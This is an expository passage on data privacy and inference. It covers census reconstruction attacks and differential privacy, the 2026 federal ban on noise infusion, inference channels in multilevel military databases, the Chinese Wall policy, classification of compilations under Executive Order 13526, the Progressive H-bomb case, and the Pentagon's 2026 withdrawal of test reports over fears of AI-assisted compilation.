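Muralidhar and Ruggles also object to how the Bureau confirmed its matches. If ten non-Hispanic white women aged 22 to 24 live on the same block, the attacker can assign their names to the ten identical records in any order, and the check will confirm every match. The names come from the attacker's list, so the check shows only that the list placed the right people on the block. Muralidhar and Ruggles calculate that only 17.4 per cent of the population is unique on a block by sex and age group. Abowd and his co-authors put the share at 44 per cent, using more precise ages.

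This objection seems right about the national totals, which include many interchangeable people. It is much weaker against the result for the 3.4 million, because each of them was the only person on their block with that sex and age band.

#### Knowing which records to trust

Even if most reconstructed records are wrong, an investigator who can calculate solution variability knows which blocks to trust and can ignore the others. Ruggles argued, in reply to Hullman's blog post *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), that so many errors would soon lead a private investigator to abandon the reconstruction as pointless.

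*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised method that reconstructs records and ranks them by how likely they are to appear in the private data, without requiring an exact solution. The method significantly outperformed guesses based on the population from which the data came, so it was using information from the published statistics about the particular people in the data. Someone planning identity theft or a hate crime could start with the highest-ranked records, even if the reconstruction as a whole was poor.

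#### Names and more sensitive facts

Kenny and colleagues argued in 2021 that an analyst could still predict people's race accurately from data protected by the Bureau's new system, which raises the question of what the protection achieved. Abowd and colleagues reply that this argument again confuses inferring something from a person's neighbourhood with disclosing that person's census answer. A surname and an address can suggest someone's race even if they never filled in a census form.

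The Bureau's comparison does not account for this fact. The attacker in the experiment has a list of names, but neither guessing method uses them. A guesser who used the names would be right about many more people who differ from their neighbours. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much an attacker would learn about race from the census, although it still shows that the tables contained individual answers.

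Abowd and his co-authors say race was only an illustration, and that similar attacks might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more people in a home than the lease allows. Those disclosures would be more harmful, but the experiment did not reconstruct households. Muralidhar and Ruggles point out that the Bureau published far less detailed tables about family relationships, so the tables might fit many different households. They also note that nobody has documented a real case of reidentification from the census tables. This is weak reassurance, since a successful attacker would have little reason to report the attack.

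### The 2020 disclosure avoidance system

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy. The simplest design would have added noise to the count for every combination of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. There are 161 billion such counts, over 500 for each person, and almost all of them are zero. Errors would also build up in the totals. If each of 10,000 blocks in a county had a typical error of 3, the county's total would have a typical error of about 300.

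The Bureau used a top-down method to avoid this. The program makes separate noisy counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts (groups of neighbouring blocks), block groups and blocks. It starts with the national figures and divides them among the states, then repeats this at each lower level so that the parts add up to the whole. For example, if a county's count is 1,003 and its two tracts have noisy counts of 412 and 597, the program might adjust the tracts to 409 and 594. Counts for large areas stay accurate because the errors in their blocks do not accumulate.

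The program also turns the results into whole numbers and raises negative counts to zero. This makes the tables easier to use but introduces new errors. Raising a negative count adds people to that cell, so the program has to subtract them from other cells to keep the larger total correct. The Bureau published each state's total population, which determines its seats in Congress, without noise.

#### How much privacy it promises

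According to Muralidhar and Ruggles, the Bureau first tested an $\varepsilon$ of 4.2 and raised it in stages after data users complained about accuracy. The final value for the tables about people was 39.91. The total covers many statistics at every geographic level, so each count used only part of it. But the guarantee to each person depends on the total, and

$$e^{39.91}\approx 2\times10^{17}.$$

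In theory, one person's answer could therefore change the probability of some results by a factor of 200 quadrillion. Muralidhar and Ruggles quote McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, as saying that an $\varepsilon$ much above 1 is not very reassuring.

The system did much better in practice than this limit suggests. Abowd and colleagues applied it and two new versions of swapping to the 2010 responses, then repeated their attack. The last column of the table covers the 3.4 million most exposed people and assumes that the attacker has the census-quality list.

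| Protection | Reconstructed records correct, using age bands | Share of matches correct for the most exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 62.6% | 77.9% |
| 2020 system | 36.6% | 21.8% |

The attack on the 2020 system was 20.2 per cent accurate, barely better than the proportional guess. Swapping half the country's households protected people much less than the 2020 system did and made most statistics far less accurate.

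The test is good evidence that the 2020 system defeats this attack, but it can't show that the system would defeat a better one. With $\varepsilon$ at 39.91, the formal guarantee is too weak to rule out a better attack succeeding, so the Bureau has to rely largely on tests like this one.

#### What it cost small areas

In blocks with fewer than ten people, only 8 per cent of the records produced by the 2020 system matched the originals, compared with 76 per cent in blocks with at least 1,000. This protects people in tiny blocks, but readers can learn little about who lives there from the published figures.

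Swapping left each block's total population and number of adults unchanged in the 2010 tables. The 2020 tables did not preserve these counts, and their figures for people no longer had to agree with those for households. Muralidhar and Ruggles list results such as blocks that contain only children, blocks with people but no households, and populated blocks that are entirely under water. They cite an estimate that over 10 per cent of the data may contain such inconsistencies, and research that found block-level figures for minorities quite inaccurate. The Bureau advises against using figures for individual blocks.

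They conclude that the 2020 data offer "neither privacy nor accuracy". The test results show that the claim about privacy is too strong, and whether the claim about accuracy holds depends on how the data are used. Many of the errors should cancel when a mapmaker combines hundreds of blocks into a district, but not when someone studies a single street.

### Lawsuits and the ban on noise

In March 2021, Alabama sued the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy in the redistricting data. That June, in *Alabama v. Department of Commerce*, a panel of three federal judges refused to block the method. The Bureau had not yet released the data, so the harm that Alabama predicted was still speculative, and the judges did not decide whether the method was lawful.

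America First Legal, a group co-founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, later brought another challenge in Florida. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026), the suit seeks to stop the Bureau from using its 2020 privacy methods in 2030 and to have the 2020 figures revised. It also challenges how the Bureau counted people in places such as dormitories and nursing homes. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, and the judge allowed a retirees' association and two students to join the defence. According to amuse's *Don't Trust the Science*, a newsletter that supports the suit, the plaintiffs announced an amended complaint in February 2026.

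The Trump administration then banned the method without waiting for a ruling. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, prohibits "noise infusion" in all statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes coarsening the preferred protection and allows suppression only as a last resort.

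The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that the ban covers swapping and synthetic data (artificial records generated to resemble real ones) as well as differential privacy. The Bureau therefore cannot return to swapping, the method it used from 1990 to 2010. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that officials still consider two random methods, probabilistic rounding and random subsampling, permissible because they leave individual records intact. Random subsampling resembles the random sample queries that Denning proposed in 1980.

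#### The reasons for the ban

A Commerce Department spokesperson said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reports that conservative groups, including America First Legal, had pressed for such a ban because they believed the methods helped Democrats in redistricting and in the division of congressional seats among the states. The noise cannot have affected that division in 2020, because the state totals contained no noise.

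Accuracy is a better argument for the order, particularly for users of small-area data. But coarsening also makes data less accurate, and it doesn't by itself stop reconstruction. If a table reports 10 to 19 residents instead of 14, an attacker can still give the solver that range as a constraint. With enough overlapping ranges, only a few solutions may remain. To protect respondents' privacy without noise, the Bureau would have to publish much less.

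#### Plans for 2030

The Census Bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce how much it publishes and in what detail, especially for small areas and small groups. In MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd, who has since left the Bureau, says the Bureau will have to completely redesign the 2030 redistricting data. He expects most political mapmakers to find the coarser version unusable. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University warns that the Bureau might be unable to publish data for some counties with only a couple of hundred people.

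The published 2020 tables will stay as they are. The Bureau plans to release sample tables for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for public comment. It expects to finish changing the methods for the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households, by 2029.

The administration has also proposed leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the 2030 count and dropping the questions on race and ethnicity, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Without those questions, the census could no longer disclose people's race and ethnicity, which the 2010 experiment set out to recover, but mapmakers would lose the figures they use to comply with the Voting Rights Act. A new president could still revoke the ban on noise before the 2030 count, though by then the Bureau will have spent years preparing to work without noise.

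## Military databases that serve users with different clearances

Adding noise to a census table can protect the people in it, but users of a flight schedule need exact entries. Military designers instead control who sees each record. A multilevel database stores records of different classifications together, labels each one with its level, such as "unclassified" or "secret", and shows users only the records their clearance covers.

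The access rules come from Bell and LaPadula's model of military security. Users can read only records at or below their clearance, and a program that has read secret data cannot write to an unclassified record. Oracle and Informix both sold such databases, which Muschalek analyses in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. The alternative is to store everything at the highest level and clear every user for it. Ashby and colleagues point out that this shuts out people who need only the harmless records and requires someone to review each of those records before releasing it.

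Bell and LaPadula's rules stop people from reading forbidden records, but people can still deduce what the records contain.

### How a rejected entry reveals a secret

Suppose a database allows each flight number to appear only once. Flight 214 is a secret reconnaissance flight, so a clerk without clearance sees nothing under that number and tries to use it for another flight. If the database rejects the entry as a duplicate, the clerk learns that a secret flight 214 exists. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a user learns something about an employee called Ann from a rejected update. The rejection leaks information because, like an auditor's refusal to give a maximum, it depends on data that the user can't see.

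A spy with secret clearance could also use such rejections to send messages to an accomplice. By creating and deleting secret records, the spy could make the accomplice's entries fail or succeed in a pattern that conveys one bit at a time. Security designers call this a covert channel, and it differs from ordinary inference because it requires an accomplice.

In 1987, Denning and others proposed a remedy called polyinstantiation. The database accepts the clerk's entry and keeps both records. It treats the label as part of the flight number, so the records no longer count as duplicates.

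| Flight | Destination | Purpose | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214 | Europe | Medical supplies | Unclassified |
| 214 | Europe | Reconnaissance | Secret |

The same conflict arises when a clerk enters the unclassified record first and an officer then tries to enter the secret one. The database could reject the secret record, but then it would have no record of the secret flight. It could overwrite the clerk's record, but the clerk might notice that it was gone. Keeping both records avoids these problems.

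Officials can also deliberately give users with lower clearances a false record as a cover story. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in the National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, explains that a blank cargo field might make an uncleared user curious, while "medical supplies" probably would not.

This leaves the database with contradictory records. An officer who sees both has to know whether the unclassified one is a cover story, a mistake or a second real flight. Rules meant to keep the data correct also become hard to enforce. Suppose a plane can carry 10 tonnes and already has 6 tonnes of secret cargo. If the database enforces the limit, it accepts 4 tonnes of unclassified cargo but rejects 5, so an uncleared clerk can work out the weight of the secret cargo. If it ignores the secret cargo, it might let the clerk book 9 tonnes and overload the plane. Ashby and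 colleagues accept that a database with inference controls can't always give uncleared users completely correct data.

### Harmless tables that reveal a mission

A cover story fails if users can find the truth elsewhere. In one example from *Inference and Cover Stories*, a reconnaissance flight has a cover record like the one for flight 214, but three other tables are unclassified. With invented names filled in, they might contain these entries:

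| Table | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flights and pilots | Flight 214 is flown by Reed |
| Pilots and units | Reed belongs to Unit 9 |
| Units and missions | Unit 9 flies reconnaissance |

Anyone who joins the tables can work out the purpose of flight 214. This way of inferring protected data from permitted data is called an inference channel.

A cover story can itself supply the link a reader needs to infer the secret. The article describes an organisation, XYZ, whose speciality in Russian is confidential. Its unclassified record gives the speciality only as "language", but includes its real telephone number to make the record usable. A reader can look up the number in an open telephone book, find the employees who share it, and then see from an open education table that they studied Russian. To prevent this inference, XYZ needs a cover story for its telephone number as well.

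### What is secret about a telephone book?

Teresa Lunt, a database security researcher, argued in 1989 that many supposed aggregation problems are really inference problems with badly chosen labels. The three flight tables are an inference problem, although they look like an aggregation problem because each is harmless and the combination is not. The secret is one fact, the purpose of flight 214. It leaks because the designer labelled it secret but left every step of another route to it unclassified. The designer can fix this by changing a label, without a rule about collections of tables.

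The intelligence agency's telephone book is a harder case. If the agency fears that readers will learn which office employs its Russian linguists, the secret is the link between people and offices. The agency can store and label that link separately, like the link between names and salaries. A reader with the whole open table of names and numbers would then not learn from it who worked where.

This doesn't help if the secret is the total number of staff, because every entry adds one to the count and there is no link to hide. Lunt's argument therefore seems right for the linguists, but the headcount is still a problem of quantity.

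Ashby and colleagues give another example that seems to fall between these two. Their fictional technology company treats each employee's degree as open information but classifies the full list, because it might reveal which critical technologies the company is working on. They ask whether the limit should be ten employees, ten per cent of them, or everyone on one project, and find no obvious answer. The company could instead follow Lunt and classify the link between employees and projects. That would hide which project needed optics experts, but a reader could still learn something from an unusual number of optics experts in the company-wide list.

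### Searching the design for other routes

A designer can look for inference channels before anyone uses the database. In 1988, Thomas Hinke proposed drawing the database as a network, with a point for each kind of information and a line for each relationship. The designer then looks for another path between two points whose direct connection is classified.

A path is as secret as its most secret step, because a user needs every step to follow it. If the steps have labels $L_1,\ldots,L_m$ and the direct connection has label $L_0$, there may be a channel whenever

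$$\max(L_1,\ldots,L_m)<L_0.$$

In the flight example, the direct connection between a flight and its purpose is secret. The path from flight to pilot to unit to purpose has three unclassified steps, so the search reports it. The search uses only the design of the tables, so it can find the problem before anyone enters data.

Such a search can raise false alarms. If Unit 9 flies both supply and reconnaissance missions, the path exists but doesn't reveal the purpose of a particular flight. DISSECT, a search tool from the research institute SRI International, therefore leaves a person to judge whether two paths mean the same thing.

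The search can also miss channels that exist only in the data. *Inference Detection in Database Systems* gives the example of job titles and salaries. A designer would not say that title determines salary, because two vice-presidents may earn different amounts. But if everyone in a junior job earns the same amount, that job title reveals their salary.

Donald Marks suggested checking the data for such patterns. If the database contains two flights by the same unit with different purposes, no sound general rule can give a flight's purpose from its unit, whatever outside facts someone adds. This guarantee is useful, but it applies only if both the clue and the secret are in the database, and it rules out only conclusions drawn with certainty. If nine of Unit 9's ten flights are for reconnaissance, an adversary can still make a good guess about the purpose of any one of them. Some patterns are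 also coincidences, so blocking them all would hide data unnecessarily.

### Raising the label of one link

After finding a channel, the designer can break it by raising the label of any one step. For flight 214, the designer could classify the pilot's name, the pilot's unit or the unit's mission. The best choice depends on who needs each table. DISSECT lets the designer assign a penalty to each change, then uses those penalties to choose a set of changes.

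One change can sometimes break several channels. Ashby and colleagues describe a method by T. Y. Lin for protecting sets of items that are dangerous only when complete. In their example the sets are

$$\{A,B,C\},\quad\{A,C,F\},\quad\{D,F,Y,Z\},\quad\{E,F,G,H\}.$$

Classifying $F$ breaks the last three sets and classifying $A$ breaks the first, so uncleared users can still see the other eight items.

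Finding the best labels is much harder in a large database. Su proved that one version of the problem, in which the designer wants to keep as much data as possible available, is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Raising a label can also open a new inference channel. Some links are already public, or the law requires the government to publish them, so changing their labels would achieve nothing.

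### Limiting how many records a user may draw

If the quantity of data is itself the danger, as with the agency's headcount, the designer can limit how much each user sees. Ashby and colleagues give an example with 1,000 entries, any 300 of which are harmless together. The designer divides them into ten blocks of 100 and lets each user open three. This is simple, but a user who needs one entry from a fourth block can't have it.

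An agency can also keep the whole telephone book classified and have an operator release one number at a time. The operator can ask callers whom they want to reach and where that person works, which a legitimate caller should know. This works for occasional calls but is impractical if thousands of people need numbers every day.

Limiting each query is not enough, because a user can send many small ones. *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) proposes counting the records each user has seen. The designer names each secret that a large enough collection of records would reveal and sets a threshold for it. The database tracks which records the user has seen, so looking up the same record twice counts only once. Queries that describe the same group in different ways count towards the same limit. For example, if everyone in Division A works in Building 1, asking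 for the division counts towards the limit for the building. As published, the method covers only databases with a single table and fairly simple queries.

LOCK Data Views, a military research project, kept a similar history and could raise the label of an answer once uncleared users had retrieved too much data. Ashby and colleagues warn that such histories may be too cumbersome in practice and do not stop users who share what they retrieve. They add that someone has to decide how long to keep the histories.

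A threshold may also fail to protect the secret it is for. Suppose a user draws 100 random entries from the telephone book, then another random 100, and finds five names in both. Biologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures in the same way, and here the estimate is

$$\frac{100\times100}{5}=2{,}000\text{ staff}.$$

The user has seen only 195 different entries, well under a limit of 300. Five matches give only a rough estimate, but that may be enough for an adversary. The designer therefore has to base the threshold on what a partial list would reveal.

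### The Chinese Wall

Banks and consultancies have a different problem with past access. An analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this professional rule into a rule for computers.

"The Chinese Wall Security Policy" groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict classes. In its example, Bank A is in one class, and Oil Company A and Oil Company B are in another. A new analyst may open any file. After opening a file on one oil company, the analyst can still open files on Bank A but not on the other oil company.

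Let $y(o)$ be the company that file $o$ concerns and $x(o)$ its conflict class. If $H$ is the set of files the analyst has already opened, the program allows $o$ only if, for every file $h$ in $H$,

$$y(o)=y(h)\quad\text{or}\quad x(o)\ne x(h).$$

Bell and LaPadula's labels can't fully reproduce this. A manager could assign each analyst a permitted combination of companies in advance, but that would remove the analysts' free choice. If an analyst fell ill, the labels would not show which colleagues couldn't take over because they had already opened a competitor's files.

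The rule requires at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest conflict class, and more may be needed if analysts choose freely which companies to work on. For example, five analysts might each choose a different one of five car manufacturers but all choose Oil Company A, so none of them could open Oil Company B's files.

Information can also cross the wall indirectly. An analyst might copy Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works for Oil Company B could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid analysts to write to one company's files if they can read another company's confidential data. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that this rule lets each user write to only one file, and only early on. His version adds walls as information moves.

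Ashby and colleagues do not count the Chinese Wall as an answer to aggregation, because it is meant to prevent conflicts of interest, and two oil companies' files need not be more secret together than apart. But a designer could apply its rule to the flight tables by treating the list of pilots on each flight and the list of unit missions as competitors, so that anyone who had opened one could not open the other. This would break the chain for each user without classifying either table, but it would obstruct a scheduler who needed both.

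### Outside knowledge

Brewer and Nash's program tracks only the files that an analyst has opened on that system, so it has no record of what the analyst learned about Oil Company B in a previous job. The other remedies also fail to account for knowledge gained outside the system. If the designer classifies the table of unit missions, the search finds no path to the purpose of flight 214, but someone who has seen cameras on Unit 9's planes can still infer that purpose.

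A designer can check the tables, their rules and their data. Ashby and colleagues list other things that people reason from, including expertise in the subject, common knowledge and common sense. Nobody can write all of this down, and it differs from one user to the next. Ashby and colleagues conclude that the inference problem has no general solution, and that designers can only partly solve restricted versions of it.

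Lipton and Wong (1984) had already warned that experts may know patterns in a population that the database's managers do not. They suggested that managers study random samples from databases of similar populations and use expert systems, which are programs that store specialists' knowledge as rules. These methods could reveal patterns the managers had missed, such as a link between job title and salary, but not what one user knew about one pilot.

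The problem would be hard even with a complete list of outside facts. Goguen and Meseguer noted that with most useful systems of reasoning, a program can eventually confirm that a secret follows from known facts, but may run forever if it does not, so the designer might never learn that the secret is safe. Thuraisingham, in *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties*, cites a 1990 result that the general inference problem is unsolvable.

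Researchers have continued to catalogue the ways people infer secrets. *The Inference Problem* (Farkas and Jajodia, 2002) surveyed the field, and *A systematic literature review of inference strategies* (Woodall and Brereton, 2010) found 127 methods in 63 sources. A designer can test a database against such a catalogue, but many methods work only if the user already has a particular piece of information, and the designer has to guess which users have it.

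## Classification by compilation in United States rules

A database designer can close an inference channel by raising the label of one table. American classification officers can also leave every item unclassified and classify only the collection. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), allows this if the compilation reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

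### What the rule requires

The compilation must reveal something that its individual items do not. An alphabetical list of unclassified addresses is easier to use than the same addresses scattered over many files, but it shows no new relationship between them. The rule's wording best fits a link between two facts, such as a flight and its purpose. It is less clear whether the rule covers a total, such as the headcount that a reader could get from an intelligence agency's telephone directory.

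The relationship that a compilation reveals must also meet the order's usual conditions for classification, including identifiable damage from disclosure. A compilation can't be classified merely because it seems more sensitive as it grows. The order forbids classification when there is significant doubt about the need for it, or when the purpose is to hide a violation of the law or spare an agency embarrassment.

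If one of the items already reveals the relationship, the compilation does not qualify. Either an official should have classified that item, or the relationship is already public.

A list that an agency compiles from newspapers arguably meets the condition that the government own, produce or control the information, because the agency produced the list. The order gives the agency no authority over an identical list that a reader compiles independently.

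### How the wording developed

Presidents have set most classification rules by executive order since 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (2010). President Carter's 1978 order prohibited officials from classifying a reference to a classified document if the reference itself disclosed nothing classified. This seemed to protect lists of unclassified titles from classification. Under President Reagan's 1982 order, the test was instead whether disclosure could cause damage "either by itself or in the context of other information", and some officials took the second half of that phrase as permission to classify compilations.

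President Clinton's 1995 order introduced the present test, which is narrower than the earlier one because almost anything can be damaging in some context. President Bush kept it in 2003 and President Obama in 2009. NASA's regulation, *Compilation* (2013) in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the test and defines a compilation as an aggregate of "pre-existing unclassified items of information".

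The rule was still in force in 2026. In *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026), the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, names Executive Order 13526 and its implementing directive as the governing rules. The July 2026 text of that directive, *Classified National Security Information* (2010) in the Code of Federal Regulations, still cites the order as its authority.

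### Who decides, and what goes on the page

American rules distinguish original classification, in which an authorised official decides that something is a secret, from derivative classification, in which an employee applies an existing decision. Derivative classifiers need training but no special authority. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide counts.

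Under the directive, classifying a compilation is normally a derivative decision, so it must be based on existing guidance. An employee who notices that a set of papers reveals something new must refer the set to an original classification authority.

Classification guidance usually comes from a guide that an authorised official approves for a particular programme or subject. Agencies must review their guides at least every five years. A guide must state precisely which elements of information need protection, the level of each, the reason, and when the protection ends. It can therefore cover a compilation only if its writers foresaw the combination, just as a search for inference channels finds only the paths in the designer's diagram.

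In a dozen instructions issued on July 21, 2008, the US Navy told its classification guide writers to consider classification by compilation whenever they updated a guide, because of the volume of data on its networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the instructions, warned that such decisions are even more subjective than ordinary classification and so are prone to misuse.

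Compilations are awkward to mark because the order requires every classified document to show which portions are classified and which are not. In a pure compilation, each paragraph is marked unclassified but the cover is marked Secret. The Defense Department's information security manual, DoD Manual 5200.01, therefore requires the document to explain why the combination is classified. Without the explanation, a later reader might reasonably assume the cover marking was a mistake.

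The portion marks also show that anyone may use a single paragraph separately, but not how much of the document a person can extract before the extract becomes secret too. E. Smith, a classification specialist, posed this problem in 1982 with an imaginary force of 500 missile silos. The location of one silo was unclassified and the locations of all 500 were classified, and Smith asked how to treat the locations of 23, 498 or 499. Under the present rule, an official would have to ask what relationship the 23 locations reveal. That is a better question than how many locations are too many, though it may have no clear answer.

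People with authorised access who think a compilation is wrongly classified can challenge it in writing. The agency should reply within 60 days, and if it has not replied within 120, they can take the challenge to an interagency appeals panel. The official who made the original decision must be able to write down the expected damage when challenged, but need not have done so at the time of the decision.

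### A worked example

Suppose four radar stations watch a stretch of coast, and other stations cover both ends. Each of the four closes for one night of maintenance in May and publishes a notice with its coverage and closing date so that local pilots and contractors can plan.

| Station | Coast covered (km) | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0 to 200 | May 3 |
| Birch | 100 to 300 | May 10 |
| Cedar | 200 to 400 | May 10 |
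| Dogwood | 300 to 500 | May 24 |

Any one station can close safely because its neighbours cover its whole stretch. But only Birch and Cedar cover the coast from 200 to 300 km, and both are closed on May 10. A calendar that combines the four notices therefore shows where and when an aircraft could cross unseen.

The calendar passes the test in section 1.7(e). The gap is a relationship between two closures, and each notice covers only one station, so neither reveals the gap. The gap falls under the order's category for vulnerabilities of systems and installations, and an official can easily describe the damage. A useful guide entry might make the closing date of a single station unclassified, but classify any list that shows two neighbouring stations closed on the same night as Secret until that night has passed.

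If an officer deletes Alder from the calendar, the gap is still visible and the other three rows stay Secret. If the officer deletes Cedar instead, the remaining rows show no gap and can be released. Both versions have three rows, so a rule based on the number of entries would treat them alike. The calendar without Cedar is not perfectly safe, since a reader who notices that Cedar is missing can look up its notice.

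Closing Cedar on May 17 instead would be a better solution than secrecy in this case, because it would remove the gap that the calendar reveals.

### Should one of the parts have been secret?

An adversary can make the same calendar from the public notices. This is the core of Quist's objection in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), a study for the Department of Energy. Arvin Quist was a classification officer at Oak Ridge, one of the original sites of the American nuclear weapons programme. He proposed that a compilation should be unclassified if every component, including its context, is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance.

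He based this on what the department called the keystone principle, under which nobody may divide classified nuclear information so finely that every piece is unclassified. By this principle, a compilation that seems to reveal a new secret is a sign that whoever wrote the guide made a mistake. They should have assumed an expert reader who already knew everything unclassified on the subject, and classified the piece that reader would need. For the radar stations, that means classifying the notice from Birch or the one from Cedar.

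Quist suspected that the Defense Department needed the compilation theory partly because its writers classified documents paragraph by paragraph. This made it easy to overlook what two paragraphs revealed together, and the theory let the writers correct that error for the document as a whole. In 1956 a committee of retired senior officers, led by a former assistant secretary of defense, had already cited the department's classified compilations as an attempt to do the impossible.

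#### Which of the arguments hold

One of Quist's arguments is arithmetical. Releasing an unclassified item causes no damage, so releasing any number of them causes a total damage of zero. This assumes that damage adds up item by item, which is exactly what the mosaic effect disproves. If $D$ is the damage from a release, the two radar notices have

$$D(\text{Birch})=D(\text{Cedar})=0,\qquad D(\text{Birch and Cedar})>0.$$

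The Birch notice does no harm only as long as the reader lacks the Cedar notice.

His argument from availability is much stronger. Keeping information secret is expensive, and the money is wasted when an adversary can get the same information fairly easily without spying. Classifying such information also makes the classification system less credible, because employees who see "Secret" on facts from a public library may take the label less seriously elsewhere.

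Quist allowed two qualifications. One applies when a compiler adds expert judgement, for example by picking out the reliable figures from a mass of bad ones. Officials can then classify what the compiler added. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, had similar guidance. Under it, the items on a list could be unclassified while the fact that the list was complete, or that it represented an official evaluation, was secret.

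The other is for associations. Technical data may be harmless until something connects them to a particular weapons programme, and Quist accepted that officials could classify the connection. The 1995 wording allows roughly this, so his objection applies less to the present rule than to the practice he was criticising. The remaining difference is where the label goes. Quist would put it on the item that shows the connection, so that nobody without clearance could assemble the whole from released parts.

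#### When no part stands out

The keystone principle is easy to apply if one component matters more than the rest. For the radar stations, the notices from Birch and Cedar are equally revealing, and pilots need both. An official could classify whichever is less useful to the public, as a designer using DISSECT would, but that choice would not be based on what the notice itself contains.

The silos are a harder case because no silo is more secret than another, and hiding one location out of 500 would protect almost nothing. The Atomic Energy Commission faced this problem with production and shipping records, which were individually trivial but could add up to a significant total. In 1959 it decided to classify enough of the records that nobody could assemble a revealing number from the rest. This approach is consistent, but somebody still has to decide how many records to classify and which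 ones. It also fails when an organisation needs the individual records to stay unclassified, as the US Army did with its list of units.

A compilation rule lets an organisation keep using its individual records while withholding the compilation, so that an adversary has to gather the items itself. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the gathering takes. Quist considered an exception for compilations that need substantial effort, and noted that the Manhattan Project had used 15 person-years as a guideline for effort in general. He rejected the exception because gathering public items takes labour but no expertise, and because copyright and trade secret law mostly do not protect labour alone.

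The comparison with copyright seems weak. Copyright law determines who may profit from a work, whereas a classification officer wants to know whether delay would prevent harm. If an adversary needs three weeks to find and compare the radar notices, and the calendar would have been available two weeks before May 10, withholding the calendar protects the coast completely. Delay protects the silos much less because they stay in place for decades.

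Quist also considered whether many Confidential items could add up to a Secret one. He reasoned that if a Confidential disclosure does 1 unit of damage and a Secret one does 100, then 100 different Confidential items should together be Secret. He thought this was sound in theory but that the rule would be unworkable. An employee cleared only for Confidential material might read one report with 60 such items and another with 50, and would then know Secret information even though neither report was Secret. To enforce the rule, the department would have to keep a record of what each employee had read, similar to the database histories that Ashby and colleagues found cumbersome.

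### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government asked a court to stop a small political magazine in Wisconsin from publishing a private citizen's compilation, an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He said that he had worked out the design by reading unclassified sources, visiting weapons plants and asking questions.

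The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government declassifies it. Executive orders would not have helped, because the government had not produced the article. It argued that the article contained restricted data. It conceded that some of the information was already public but claimed that it could suppress even public information if publishing it in compiled form threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find everything in the article.

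Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, 1979. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not in the public realm and that it might help a country get a bomb sooner. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a bomb also takes a large industrial effort. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously restrict free speech, but one against the government could contribute to nuclear annihilation.

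His finding about the missing concepts weakens the case as a precedent for compilation. If the concepts were absent from public sources, Morland had inferred a specific secret, and the injunction does not depend on the government's broader claim about wholly public facts. In Quist's terms, Morland had added substantive value by working out which pieces of information mattered and how they fitted together.

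The magazine's side then found that reports with detailed weapons information had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library after officials declassified them by mistake. Warren kept the injunction in place. In September, while the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day. The appeals court never ruled on the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

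Hansen's letter supports Quist's point about availability, since a second amateur had reached similar conclusions. But Hansen wrote it after months of publicity about the case. By suing, the government had told everyone that Morland's account was accurate enough to be dangerous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance would protect that sort of official evaluation. An outsider with several plausible designs would have learned a lot from knowing which one the government wanted to suppress.

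### Compilation by AI

Morland and Hansen had to read and compare their sources themselves. On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office restricted access to 25 years of its annual reports because software might now do this for adversaries. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the office's explanation that adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Readers now need a military access card, which requires a background check, to see the reports.

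The Pentagon did not classify the reports, so section 1.7(e) did not require an official to identify a particular relationship that the reports reveal or describe the damage from disclosing it. Congress had also tried to keep the reports public. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues in *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents* (2026) that the removal appears to break two laws. One requires the office's annual report to be unclassified and free of dissemination controls, and the other requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

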